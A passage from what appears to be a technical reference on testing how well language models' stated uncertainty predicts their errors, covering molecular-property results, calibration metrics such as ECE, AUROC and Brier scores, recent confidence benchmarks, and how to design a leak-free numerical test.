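On the antiviral data, Sonnet 5.5 was more accurate overall but ranked its errors less well, so its advantage in the most certain half is unclear. With 60 or more examples, keeping only that half reduced TabPFN's error by 33% to 51%, while the median reduction for the language models was 16% to 32%. A smaller reduction doesn't necessarily mean a worse ranking, because a model's errors may vary less in expected size. If the spreads were reliable and log-normal, the reduction would be 21% for a $\beta$ of 0.25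 and 44% for a $\beta$ of 0.5.

The stated deviations partly reflect how unfamiliar a molecule is. With 30 examples, their median rank correlation with the molecule's similarity to its closest example was −0.56. The correlation between similarity and error was −0.21, so the stated deviations were more strongly related to unfamiliarity than the errors were.

### Whether 0.4 is weak or strong

The paper's abstract says the stated uncertainty ranks the errors "weakly". That judgement needs a reference value, and the ceiling formula given earlier doesn't provide one because it applies to ordinary correlation, not rank correlation.

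A simple case shows how much the reference can vary. Suppose half the molecules have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation $k$ times that of the other half, and the model states both deviations correctly. A randomly chosen hard molecule then has a larger error than an easy one with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k$, and the expected rank correlation in a large test is

$$\rho = \sqrt{3}\left(\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan k - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

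This gives an expected correlation for a perfect report of 0.35 when $k = 2$ and 0.51 when $k = 3$. A correlation of 0.4 would be above the first value and well below the second.

In *Uncertain of uncertainties?*, Rasmussen, Duan and colleagues (2023) calculate a reference value for the rank correlation on real data using random stand-in truths, as in the rescaled correlation described earlier. They draw each error from a normal distribution with the stated standard deviation, then average the rank correlation over the simulated sets, typically 1,000 of them. They also report that chemists without a reference value had interpreted such correlations differently. One group took correlations between 0.2 and 0.65 as evidence of "a useful proxy for error", while another saw 0.52 as a reason for doubt.

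*Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values* (Pernot, 2024) reports results for a linear model and a Gaussian process that both predict properties of perovskites, a class of crystals. Each had a rank correlation of 0.40. The simulated reference was 0.42 for the linear model and 0.50 for the Gaussian process, so 0.40 was about right for the linear model but clearly too low for the Gaussian process. When Pernot simulated errors with heavier tails, the references fell to 0.40 and 0.48. Because the shape of the errors is usually unknown, he advises against using the correlation alone to validate or compare methods.

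The simulated reference value is a ceiling on the correlation only if the stated deviations are correct. For one neural network, Rasmussen and colleagues observed a correlation of 0.23 but simulated a reference of 0.13, which was too low because the stated deviations varied too little. After they refitted the deviations over a wider range, the reference rose to 0.24 and the observed correlation stayed at 0.23.

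Busch and colleagues do not report such references, but their published data contain the stated deviations needed to simulate them.

### Coarse values and ties

Language models tend to state the same few standard deviations. The 450 replies in a cell of the main run contain only 7 to 37 different values. Averaging over three calls creates some new ones, but the median number of different values is still only 30 for 150 molecules. The cut for the most certain half therefore fell inside a group of tied molecules in 286 of 336 cells, which include runs with other sets of examples.

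Busch and colleagues handle this by filling the remaining places at random and calculating the expected result. Let $K$ be the number of places (here 75) and $b$ the number of molecules below the tied value. If the mean squared error is $M_b$ for those molecules and $M_t$ for the tied ones, the expected value for the selected half is

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{b\,M_b + (K-b)\,M_t}{K}.$$

If 60 molecules are below 0.5 and 40 are exactly at 0.5, each of the 40 gets a weight of 15/40. Without this rule, the order of the molecules in the file could change the root-mean-square error of the certain half by up to 0.23 in the main run, though typically by 0.03.

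Confidence stated in percent is also coarse. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that six models used only 15 to 28 of the 101 available values. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, show that how ties are treated can reverse a ranking of methods. They plotted accuracy against the share of answers rejected. A method based on agreement among four samples ranked first of five when straight lines joined the points at successive thresholds, and last when the curve moved in steps.

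They recommend steps, which suit a user who has to accept or reject a whole tied group. A user who can choose at random within the group would see a gradual change, as in Busch and colleagues' rule. Such curves reach 100% accuracy by convention when every answer is rejected, but neither user could achieve that final rise. Straight lines therefore overstate the performance of a method with few thresholds over that last stretch.

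Ties also affect the rank correlation. In the two-group example with $k = 3$, adding tiny random differences to the stated deviations would lower the correlation from 0.51 to 0.44, although they would be just as informative in practice, so a simulated reference has to preserve the ties. In tests of size, tied molecules should stay in the same bin, because splitting them makes the result depend on the order of the data, as Pernot (2023) found in *Stratification of uncertainties recalibrated by isotonic regression*.

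### Repeat spread against stated deviation

The repeat spread, which is the standard deviation of the three predictions, ranked the errors better than the stated deviation in only 8 of the 126 clean cells, but in 24 of the 42 ESOL cells. For Sonnet 5.5 with 976 ESOL examples, the rank correlation with the errors was 0.65 for the repeat spread and 0.40 for the stated deviation.

The clean result favours the stated deviation, but three answers give a very noisy estimate of spread. Suppose the answers vary in exact proportion to the expected size of the error. In the two-group example, a hard molecule's three answers would differ more than an easy one's with probability $k^2/(k^2+1)$. The expected rank correlation would be 0.18 for $k=2$ and 0.35 for $k=3$, compared with 0.35 and 0.51 for deviations stated exactly. The study therefore shows that asking for a deviation works better than asking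 the question three times, but not whether it would still work better than asking 20 or 50 times.

Combining repeat spread with stated uncertainty hardly helped on clean data. The researchers added the variance of the three predictions (with divisor 3) to the average squared stated deviation. Across the 126 clean cells, the median change in rank correlation was 0.00, and the correlation increased in 68 cells. On ESOL, the combination improved the correlation in all 42 cells, by a median of 0.03.

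### How memorized answers make spread look informative

When a model recalls a published value, its error is close to zero and its repeated answers tend to agree. When it has to estimate, its errors are larger and its answers vary more. In a test that mixes the two cases, spread will therefore predict error even if it can't distinguish better estimates from worse ones. If the model recalls half the values and its errors on the rest are twice as large, an uncertainty measure that only distinguishes recall from estimation would have an expected rank correlation of 0.35 with error.

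The ESOL results fit this explanation. Busch and colleagues compared two groups of molecules, 63 whose value at least one model had reproduced and 50 whose value no model had reproduced. With 976 examples, Sonnet 5.5 gave the same prediction three times for 38% of the first group and 18% of the second. The table also shows the root mean square of the error divided by the stated deviation. The target is 1, and a higher value means the stated deviations were too small for the errors.

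| | Error, recalled | Error, never recalled | Error / deviation, recalled | Error / deviation, never recalled | Error / deviation, all 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 1.27 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.92 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.00 |
| TabPFN | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 1.36 | 1.05 |

Sonnet 5.5's deviations were too large for the recalled molecules and too small for the others, but their size looks roughly right over all 150 molecules. Memorization can therefore distort a test of size as well as a test of order.

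The grouping uses the true values, which can make a forecaster look faulty, but lucky guesses explain little here because errors with a standard deviation of 0.4 would fall within 0.005 of the truth only about 1% of the time. A more serious problem is that the recalled molecules are also easier. TabPFN cannot recall published values, yet its errors were also smaller on these molecules. Its rank correlations on ESOL were about as high as those of the language models, roughly 0.4 to 0.6. Some of the higher correlation on ESOL may therefore come from real differences in difficulty.

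Knowing which answers a model recalls is useful to someone whose questions cover a similar mix of familiar and unfamiliar facts, but it doesn't help a chemist with 500 newly designed molecules, because none of them has a published value to recall.

Recall also changes which spread counts as correct. In FreeSolv, a collection of energies for dissolving molecules in water, most entries have an assumed measurement uncertainty of 0.6 kcal/mol. Busch and colleagues found one model with a median error of 0.020 kcal/mol. If that model had stated a deviation of 0.6 to match the measurement uncertainty, the deviation would have been far too large by a spread-skill test.

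Removing memorization after the fact is difficult. The screening study disguised the molecules in 12 combinations of model and dataset by substituting characters in their text. This reduced the number of flagged combinations from 10 to 3, but errors rose in every case, partly because the disguise also hid the chemistry. In its test based on official life tables, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps only the 4,188 of 8,261 answers that show no evidence of memorized data, although a model can recall a number without leaving any sign. Data that the models are unlikely to have seen, such as the antiviral measurements from a 2025 challenge, are safer.

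### The size test that the data would allow

Apart from the ESOL figures, Busch and colleagues do not compare the size of the models' stated deviations with the size of their errors. Their repository contains the replies from every call, which is enough to calculate the spread-skill ratio for each model on the clean datasets. The ratio should use the error of each single prediction, because each stated deviation describes one prediction and the average of three is somewhat more accurate. Measurement noise does not need to be subtracted, because the prompt asks for a distribution of the measured value and the stated deviation should already include it.

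The share of measured values within one stated standard deviation should be near 68%, with a standard error of about four percentage points for 150 molecules. Splitting the molecules into three bins of 50 by stated deviation would check the size of both small and large deviations to within about 10% per bin. Pooling the context sizes would not make these figures much more precise, because every context size uses the same test molecules.

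Rasmussen and colleagues tested nine random forests, which average many decision trees, on a measure related to lipophilicity. The rank correlations were only 0.10 to 0.14. For seven of the nine, the overall distribution of errors matched the stated spreads almost perfectly, but checking the bins showed that the small spreads were too small and the large ones too large. In the forest with the most training data, the error in the highest bin was nearly twice that in the lowest, so the spreads still separated better predictions from worse ones with a rank correlation of 0.14.

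## Verbalized confidence and what existing benchmarks detect

In the molecular study, the size of each prediction's error was known, but most benchmarks of verbalized confidence record only whether an answer was right. On such data, a spread-skill test becomes equivalent to the calibration checks that language-model researchers already use, and it can no longer distinguish small errors from large ones.

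### When an answer is only right or wrong

Let $y$ be 1 if an answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $p$ be the model's stated probability of being right. If the statement is reliable, $y$ has mean $p$ and variance

$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)p^2 = p(1-p).$$

So the model has no separate spread to report. Stating 90% implies a standard deviation of 0.3, and stating 50% implies 0.5. The average of the squared error $(p-y)^2$ over many questions is the Brier score, and the spread-skill ratio becomes

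$$\text{SSR} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_k (p_k-y_k)^2}}.$$

This ratio can miss obvious faults. If a share $a$ of the answers with stated confidence $p$ is right, their average squared error is

$$p(1-p) + (1-2p)(a-p).$$

The second term should be zero. It is zero when $a=p$, but also when $p$ is 50%, however often those answers are right. It also changes sign at 50%. Suppose a model states 80% for half its answers and 20% for the rest, and is right on 70% of the first group and 10% of the second. Its confidence is ten points too high in both groups, yet the ratio is 1. Sorting the answers by variance wouldn't separate the groups, because both have a variance of 0.16.

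The tester should therefore sort the answers by $p$ itself and compare the stated confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. The resulting reliability diagram is the binned spread-skill test for answers scored only as right or wrong.

### Four measures on one example

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces a reliability diagram to one number. With $n_b$ of the $N$ answers in bin $b$, mean confidence $\bar{p}_b$ and accuracy $a_b$,

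$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar{p}_b - a_b\bigr|.$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A rejection curve, the counterpart of the sparsification curve, shows how accuracy rises as a user rejects the least confident answers.

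Suppose a model correctly answers 45 of 50 easy questions and 25 of 50 hard ones. Three versions of the model give the same answers and differ only in the confidence they state.

| | Informed | Constant | Overconfident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence on easy and hard questions | 90%, 50% | 70%, 70% | 98%, 90% |
| Spread-skill ratio | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
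| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Accuracy after rejecting the least confident half | 90% | 70% | 90% |

The constant version always states its average accuracy, 70%. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, so its ECE is zero. But its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers, so a user who wants to reject half of them has to pick at random. Shrivastava, Kumar and Liang (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, give the same warning about a model that is right half the time and always states 50%. They therefore rely mainly on the area under the rejection curve. In this example, that area is 0.84 for the informed version and 0.70 for the constant one.

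The Brier score responds to both faults. With average accuracy $\bar{a}$, and one bin for each stated value, it splits into

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\bar{p}_b-a_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(a_b-\bar{a})^2 \;+\; \bar{a}(1-\bar{a}).$$

The first term penalizes confidence that is too high or too low. The second rewards bins that differ in accuracy, and the third depends only on overall accuracy. The overconfident version gets the same reward as the informed one (0.04) but has a penalty of 0.083.

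Like the correlation between spread and error, AUROC has a ceiling below 1. If every stated probability is correct, and $p$ and $p'$ are the confidences for two randomly chosen questions,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\mathbb{E}\,|p-p'|}{4\,\bar{a}(1-\bar{a})}.$$

This gives the informed version its 0.74. A perfectly calibrated model whose confidence varies evenly between 85% and 95% would reach only 0.59.

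### Percentages from recent models

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian et al., 2023) proposed asking models to state a probability, because training on human feedback can damage the calibration of their token probabilities. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong et al., 2023) found that the stated probabilities were often too high, though less so for more capable models.

A model's ECE also depends heavily on the questions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) reports an ECE of 0.45 for GPT-4o on the difficult questions of SimpleQA, where it was right 35% of the time, and 0.07 on the easier TriviaQA, where it was right 90% of the time. Offering four possible answers to each SimpleQA question raised accuracy to 73% and cut the ECE to 0.04, but the model's average stated confidence may have changed very little. ECE is at least the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average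 confidence was at most 80% without the options and between 70% and 77% with them.

The prompt also affects the results. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) compares three prompts. With the first, the model gives an answer and a confidence. With the second, it gives two guesses with a probability each. With the third, which the paper proposes, it lists every possible answer, with probabilities that add up to 1, and includes "None of the above" when the list can't be complete. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, along with the Brier score it would get if it gave its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question.

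| | ECE | AUROC | Brier | Brier, constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, one confidence | 0.263 | 0.648 | 0.263 | 0.202 |
| Multiple choice, two guesses | 0.178 | 0.734 | 0.197 | 0.205 |
| Multiple choice, full distribution | 0.136 | 0.760 | 0.163 | 0.204 |
| Open questions, one confidence | 0.277 | 0.679 | 0.288 | 0.220 |
| Open questions, two guesses | 0.186 | 0.705 | 0.240 | 0.228 |
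| Open questions, full distribution | 0.100 | 0.718 | 0.210 | 0.221 |

With the plain prompt, a user who knew the average accuracy would have done better to assume it than to rely on the stated confidence. The full distribution did better than the average accuracy, clearly on multiple-choice questions and narrowly on open ones. For the small model Qwen3-4B, however, it did worse than a constant on open questions, with a Brier score of 0.333 against 0.219.

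Wang and colleagues also trained models with the reward $y-(c-y)^2$, where $c$ is the stated confidence. A model whose chance of being right is $a$ receives $a^2-(c-a)^2$ on average, so it gains by being accurate and by stating $c=a$. Among versions of Qwen3-8B trained this way, asking for a full distribution instead of a single confidence lowered the Brier score on multiple-choice questions from 0.296 to 0.219. The AUROC rose only from 0.672 to 0.680, so the confidence values improved but their ranking of the answers barely did.

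### Benchmarks of 2026

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. Gemini was right 82.7% of the time, for which a constant confidence would score 0.143, so its confidence did carry information about individual answers.

Five models scored worse than 0.1875, which the paper calls the calibrated-random baseline. This is the value of $p(1-p)$ for someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence. But a score above it doesn't prove poor calibration. A model that is right 70% of the time and always states 70% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21. Only a score above 0.25, the largest possible value of $p(1-p)$, proves poor calibration by itself. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite exceeded that threshold with a score of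 0.367.

The mixture of questions may also make confidence look better at separating right answers from wrong ones than it is. The benchmark combines calculations, spatial puzzles, words from specific places in books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. A human volunteer answered 88%, 92%, 56% and 28% of these correctly, respectively. (The four figures average 66%, though the paper gives an overall accuracy of 70.5%.) Stating 66% every time would score 0.224. Stating the right average for each type would score 0.157 without distinguishing between questions of the same type. The volunteer scored 0.105, so more than half of the improvement over a constant could have come from recognizing the type of question.

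Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, had newer models act as analysts searching a folder of financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, and its accuracy was 82.9%. Claude Fable 5 was right on 95% of the 97 answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, and on 65% of the 20 it gave with 80% to 89% confidence. If answers in the same confidence bin are treated as tied, Fable 5 has an AUROC of about 0.72 and GPT-5.6-sol has an AUROC of 0.5, which is no better than chance.

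These figures come from 41 questions asked three times, and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their format, which makes a model look overconfident. Across all six models, 72% of the answers graded wrong had a confidence of 80% or more when irrelevant documents filled the folder, but a provisional regrading lowered that share to about 50%.

The percentage can also depend on who appears to have given the answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answers appeared as the user's and as high as 60% when they appeared as the model's. The paper found no clear difference overall between the confidence given to right and wrong answers.

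### Confidence in words

To compute a Brier score, a tester must assign a number to a phrase such as "probably", and readers disagree about what that number should be. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) represents the possible readings of a statement as a beta distribution, whose mean is the typical reading and whose width shows how much readers disagree. If readers take a phrase to mean 70% on average, with a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, their average Brier score will be 0.02 worse than if the model had written 70%. That is half the difference between the informed and constant versions in the example above.

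A tester can avoid the conversion by grouping answers by phrase and measuring how often each group is right. This shows whether "almost certainly" answers are right more often than "probably" answers, but not whether readers expect the accuracy that each phrase actually has.

### Confidence against the size of an error

For numerical answers, the tester can keep the size of the error and ask for confidence within a tolerance. If a model is confident with probability $p$ that its estimate is within $t$ of the truth, and its errors are normal and centred on zero, its implied standard deviation is

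$$\sigma = \frac{t}{\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right)}.$$

In the museum example from the first section, 70% confidence that 420,000 is right to within 10% implies a standard deviation of about 41,000 visitors. This can be compared directly with the 59,000 implied by the stated range and the repeat spread of 24,000. The tester can then run the binned test on the spread implied by the confidence, expressing $t$ and the errors as logarithms of ratios if the questions differ in scale.

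Counting only hits and misses would waste data. If errors are normally distributed, estimating their spread from hit counts takes about 1.8 times as many questions as estimating it from the errors themselves when 70% of answers fall within the tolerance, and about 18 times as many when only 10% do.

The closest existing test of this kind is LifeEval, part of *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The study covers 11 models from 2024 and 2025 and six sets of questions, with an overall average confidence of 88% and accuracy of 79%. In LifeEval, a model is given a person's sex and minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the actual probability. The last two columns below are rough conversions that use the formula above, count age in whole years, and ignore differences between the starting ages.

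| Tolerance | Average confidence | Actual probability | Standard deviation implied by confidence | Standard deviation implied by actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% | 3 years | 12 years |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% | 16 years | 12 years |

The actual probabilities at both tolerances fit a spread of about 12 years. The stated confidences don't fit any single spread, because they change too little with the tolerance. A test at only one tolerance would therefore have found either strong overconfidence or mild underconfidence, depending on the tolerance chosen.

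The study measures this insensitivity by regressing overconfidence on difficulty. The slope is 0 if confidence fully tracks the actual probability and 1 if it ignores difficulty. It averaged 0.17 for the five reasoning models and 0.73 for the six others, and was almost 1 for Claude Haiku 3. The correlation between confidence and actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. Unlike correlations between spread and error, these can reach 1, because the life tables give the actual probability rather than a single random outcome.

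### Rank-Calibration for graded text

Text answers can also be wrong to different degrees. A benchmark may score each answer from 0 to 1 by its overlap with a reference answer, then count every score above some threshold as correct. *Uncertainty in Language Models* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the threshold can determine which uncertainty measure performs best. For GPT-3.5 on TriviaQA, the negative log-probability of the answer had a worse AUROC than the other measures when the threshold was below 0.2 and the best AUROC when it was above 0.8.

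Their alternative, Rank-Calibration, requires only that average quality fall as uncertainty rises. Write $\text{reg}(u)$ for the expected quality of answers with uncertainty $u$, and let $U$ and $U'$ be the uncertainties of two independent answers. The rank-calibration error is

$$\text{RCE} = \mathbb{E}_U\Bigl[\,\bigl|\,P_{U'}\bigl(\text{reg}(U') \ge \text{reg}(U)\bigr) - P_{U'}(U' \le U)\,\bigr|\,\Bigr].$$

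To estimate the RCE, the tester sorts the answers into bins of equal size by uncertainty and ranks the bins by average quality. Suppose five bins, from least to most uncertain, have average qualities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3. The second and third bins are in the wrong order, each one place off out of a possible four, so the RCE is (0.25 + 0.25)/5, or 0.1.

This is the closest earlier method to a binned spread-skill test for text. It works for any measure of uncertainty, whatever its units, including semantic entropy. But it compares only ranks, so average qualities of 0.52, 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.48 also give an RCE of 0.1, although the uncertainty in that case is nearly useless. Huang and colleagues prove that RCE and ECE can take any combination of values above 0 and up to 0.5, so a tester needs both.

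Uninformative reports also give confusing results. By the definition, a constant uncertainty has an RCE of 0, because all answers tie on both counts, while a random one has an RCE of 0.5. But when RCE is estimated from binned data, chance differences in quality put the bins in a random order, so a random report scores about 0.35 on average with 20 bins. A constant one, split into bins arbitrarily, scores about 0.5. One measure of how much sampled answers differ scored 0.28 to 0.30 for Llama-2-chat on the SQuAD questions at a temperature of 1, not far from the 0.35 of a random report.

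A spread-skill test would add the average error in each bin to the ranking, and it has to use the error of the report under test. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, asked models whether a summary was, for example, coherent, and compared their confidence with experts' ratings of the summary. This shows whether confidence can serve as a quality score. Testing whether confident judgements are more accurate would also require the models to rate each summary on the experts' scale. A tester could then sort the differences between the models' and experts' ratings by confidence.

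Hsiao also reports a measure called "Spread", which is how evenly a model's confidence values fill the scale from 0 to 1. This differs from the spread in this reference. A warning against overconfidence and a request to argue both sides raised Hsiao's Spread from 76% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, while calibration error fell from 8.9% to 3.8%. Confidence values chosen at random would have a Spread close to 100%.

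### Answer length as a hidden cause

An uncertainty measure can appear to predict errors because the same irrelevant feature affects both the measure and the grading. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) identifies answer length as such a feature. The news forecasts had a similar problem when their widths and errors were divided by the same quantity.

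Suppose the reference answer to a question about a museum's architect is "Frank Gehry". One model answers "Frank Gehry", and another answers "The museum was designed by Frank Gehry". If every word has a probability of 0.9, the short answer has a probability of 0.81 and the long one 0.48, so the long one looks more uncertain. ROUGE-L, a common grading method, combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference (two of seven) with the share of the reference that the answer contains (all of it). The long answer scores 0.44, which is below the usual threshold of 0.5, so it is marked wrong. The uncertainty measure then appears to have detected an error, even though the answer is correct.

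A small bias in grading can make an uninformative predictor of error look informative. Suppose half of a model's answers are short and half long, and 70% of each are right. Length then doesn't predict error, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the grader marks 30% of the correct long answers as wrong, the measured AUROC rises to 0.61.

Santilli and colleagues tested eight uncertainty measures with seven grading methods, on four models and four datasets. Response length alone did about as well as dedicated uncertainty measures when grading relied on word overlap or text similarity, but came last when another language model judged the answers. Language model judges also agreed best with human annotators on 450 sampled answers. Santilli and colleagues still recommend checking the judge against people, because it can share biases other than length with the uncertainty measure, particularly if one model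 supplies both.

### What each benchmark checks

The table compares these confidence tests with the numerical ones from earlier sections: FermiEval, OpenEstimate, QuantSightBench, CausalDS and the molecular study. A dash marks a check that doesn't apply. "Size at each level" means comparing the reported uncertainty with the errors separately for low and high reported uncertainty. None of the tests of stated ranges, distributions or standard deviations does this, so a model could do well on all of them even if its small spreads are too small and its large spreads too large.

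| Source | Report tested | Error measure | Average size | Ordering | Size at each level | Histogram shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Stated probability | Right or wrong | Yes | Only within the Brier score | Yes | – |
| Wang and colleagues | Probabilities of possible answers | Right or wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Sánchez | Stated percentage | Right or wrong | Yes | Only through the bins | Yes | – |
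| Shrivastava and colleagues | Stated or relative confidence | Right or wrong | No | Yes | No | – |
| *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (LifeEval) | Confidence within a tolerance | Known probability of a hit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Any uncertainty score | Graded quality | No | Yes | No | No |
| *LLMs are Overconfident* | Range | Inside or outside, interval score | Yes | No | No | No |
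| *OpenEstimate* | Distribution | Distance from the mean, CRPS | Yes | Yes | No | Four bars |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | Range | Inside or outside, interval score | Yes | Distorted by the divisor | No | No |
| Leban and colleagues | Interval computed from data | Inside or outside | Yes | Between noise levels | No | Type of miss only |
| Busch and colleagues | Standard deviation | Absolute error | Only on ESOL | Yes | No | No |

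## Running the test on a language model

None of the stated-range benchmarks compared above checks whether small and large spreads are each the right size. A tester can check this with a few hundred numerical questions. The tester should fix the questions, the error scale, the subject groups and the rules for faulty replies before comparing any answer with the truth, because a tester who sets them later can choose ones that favour a result.

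### Choosing questions

Memorized answers can make spread look informative, as they did on the ESOL data. To avoid this, a test can use measurements published after the model's release or statistics that nobody has published. *OpenEstimate*, for example, used averages of randomly filtered data and required each added filter condition to shift the average by at least 5%.

Forecasts of numbers that nobody knows yet are safest, but the tester may have to wait months for the outcomes. Many researchers instead run a backtest, which asks for a forecast as of some past date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways the outcome can leak into such a test.

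- **Knowledge cutoffs.** A version of GPT-4o gave October 2023 as the end of its knowledge. When the system prompt said November instead, it described a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi on 15 November. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the visit in October. The model's release date is a safer boundary, provided the developer hasn't since added newer facts to the system prompt.
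- **Search.** A search for "jan 6" restricted to pages from before 2020 returned pages about US politics, an association that dates from 2021. A fixed archive with reliable dates avoids most of this.
- **Selection of questions.** Suppose a tester in 2026 asks for forecasts, as of 2020, of the year in which various planned museums will open, and includes only those that have opened. No correct answer can then be later than 2026. Paleka and colleagues found giveaways of this kind in at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and 10% in another. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now.

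The answer must also have been unknown on the forecast date. Two of the three sample questions that Qin and Andriushchenko print had public answers before their forecasting period began in September 2025. Governments agreed on the climate finance figure of $300 billion a year in November 2024, and news outlets had reported the Air India crash's death toll of 260 by July 2025. A model that finds such an answer by searching will have a narrow range and a small error, so mixing these questions with real forecasts would create the same false relationship as memorization.

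Comparing accuracy before and after the cutoff doesn't settle whether a backtest has leaked. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models only on questions resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier of these questions, because a model knows more about the period just before those questions. Zhang and Stadie suggest looking for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, or comparing the model with one whose cutoff precedes all the outcomes. Both methods need plenty of data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a study of models that read central-bank statements, found too few outcomes within a year to tell whether a model remembered individual quarters.

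Even a partial leak can distort the result. If leaked information moves every estimate halfway to the truth, the squared error falls by 75%. If the spread stays the same, a model whose spread-skill ratio should be 0.5 will appear to have a perfect ratio of 1.

### Putting errors on one scale

For positive quantities, the tester should take the natural logarithm of every estimate, range limit and true value before calculating anything else. An error of 0.1 then means about 10%, and 0.69 means a factor of two. On this scale the five museum answers have a spread of 0.06, and their mean is 0.13 below the true count.

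*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation in which overconfident models got the best results when the logarithm was applied to the score, instead of to the forecasts and outcomes before scoring.

Medians and other quantiles keep their meaning on the new scale, but means don't, as *Forecasting* (2020) explains. If a model states a mean $m$ and a standard deviation $s$, and the distribution is log-normal, the spread of the logarithm is

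$$\sigma_{\log} = \sqrt{\ln\left(1+\frac{s^2}{m^2}\right)},$$

and the median is $m\,e^{-\sigma_{\log}^2/2}$. A mean of 100,000 with a standard deviation of 150,000 thus becomes a median of about 55,000 and a spread of 1.09. It is simpler to ask for the median and a range.

Logarithms suit quantities whose errors grow in proportion to their size. Bosse and colleagues check whether this holds by regressing the logarithm of the score on the logarithm of the median forecast. A slope of 1 supports taking logarithms, and a slope of 0.5 supports taking square roots. For European COVID-19 forecasts, the slopes were between 0.83 and 0.89. The year a museum opened needs no transformation, because an error of ten years is the same size in any century.

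*LLMs are Overconfident* rounds its answer key to whole powers of ten, which adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.29 powers of ten, or nearly a factor of two. A test of spread would have to account for this error.

Zero has no logarithm, so a common solution is to use $\ln(1+y)$, but the error then depends on the unit. If a museum had no visitors and the model estimates 5,000, the error is 8.5 when the unit is one visitor and 1.8 when it is a thousand visitors. *Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) reanalysed economics papers that used a similar transformation. In half of them, multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than its original size.

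The cleanest solution is to leave out questions whose answer could plausibly be zero. The tester has to judge this from the question, because removing only the questions whose answer turned out to be zero would select by outcome. If zeros matter, the model can give the probability that the answer is zero and a range for the answer if it is positive, and the tester can score the two separately.

Another option is to use $\ln(y+a)$ with a constant $a$ fixed in advance. Bosse and colleagues find that the constant has little effect on values above $5a$ and a negligible effect above $50a$. The report of the results should state which rule was chosen, and the same rule has to cover ranges whose lower limit is zero.

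### Collecting estimates, ranges and repeats

For each question, the tester makes two kinds of request, always in a new conversation. One is for a best estimate only, and the tester repeats it ten or more times. The other is for a median and then an 80% range that leaves 10% on each side. The prompt should specify the unit and the date the number refers to.

The tester compares the range with the error of the median given in the same reply, not with the error of the range's midpoint. The tester also compares the spread of the repeated answers with the error of their mean. Comparing that mean with the median shows whether asking for a range changes the estimate.

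The test should use the same temperature that users of the model will have. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering it to reduce noise, because that changes the behaviour being tested. Providers can also change a model without notice, so Busch and colleagues used a single provider for each model and recorded the dates.

### Refusals, unit mistakes and extreme misses

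If a model declines hard questions, its root-mean-square error will be smaller than if it had answered them all. Suppose its errors have a standard deviation of 1 on 100 easy questions and 3 on 100 hard ones. If it declines 60 of the hard ones, its root-mean-square error falls from 2.24 to 1.81.

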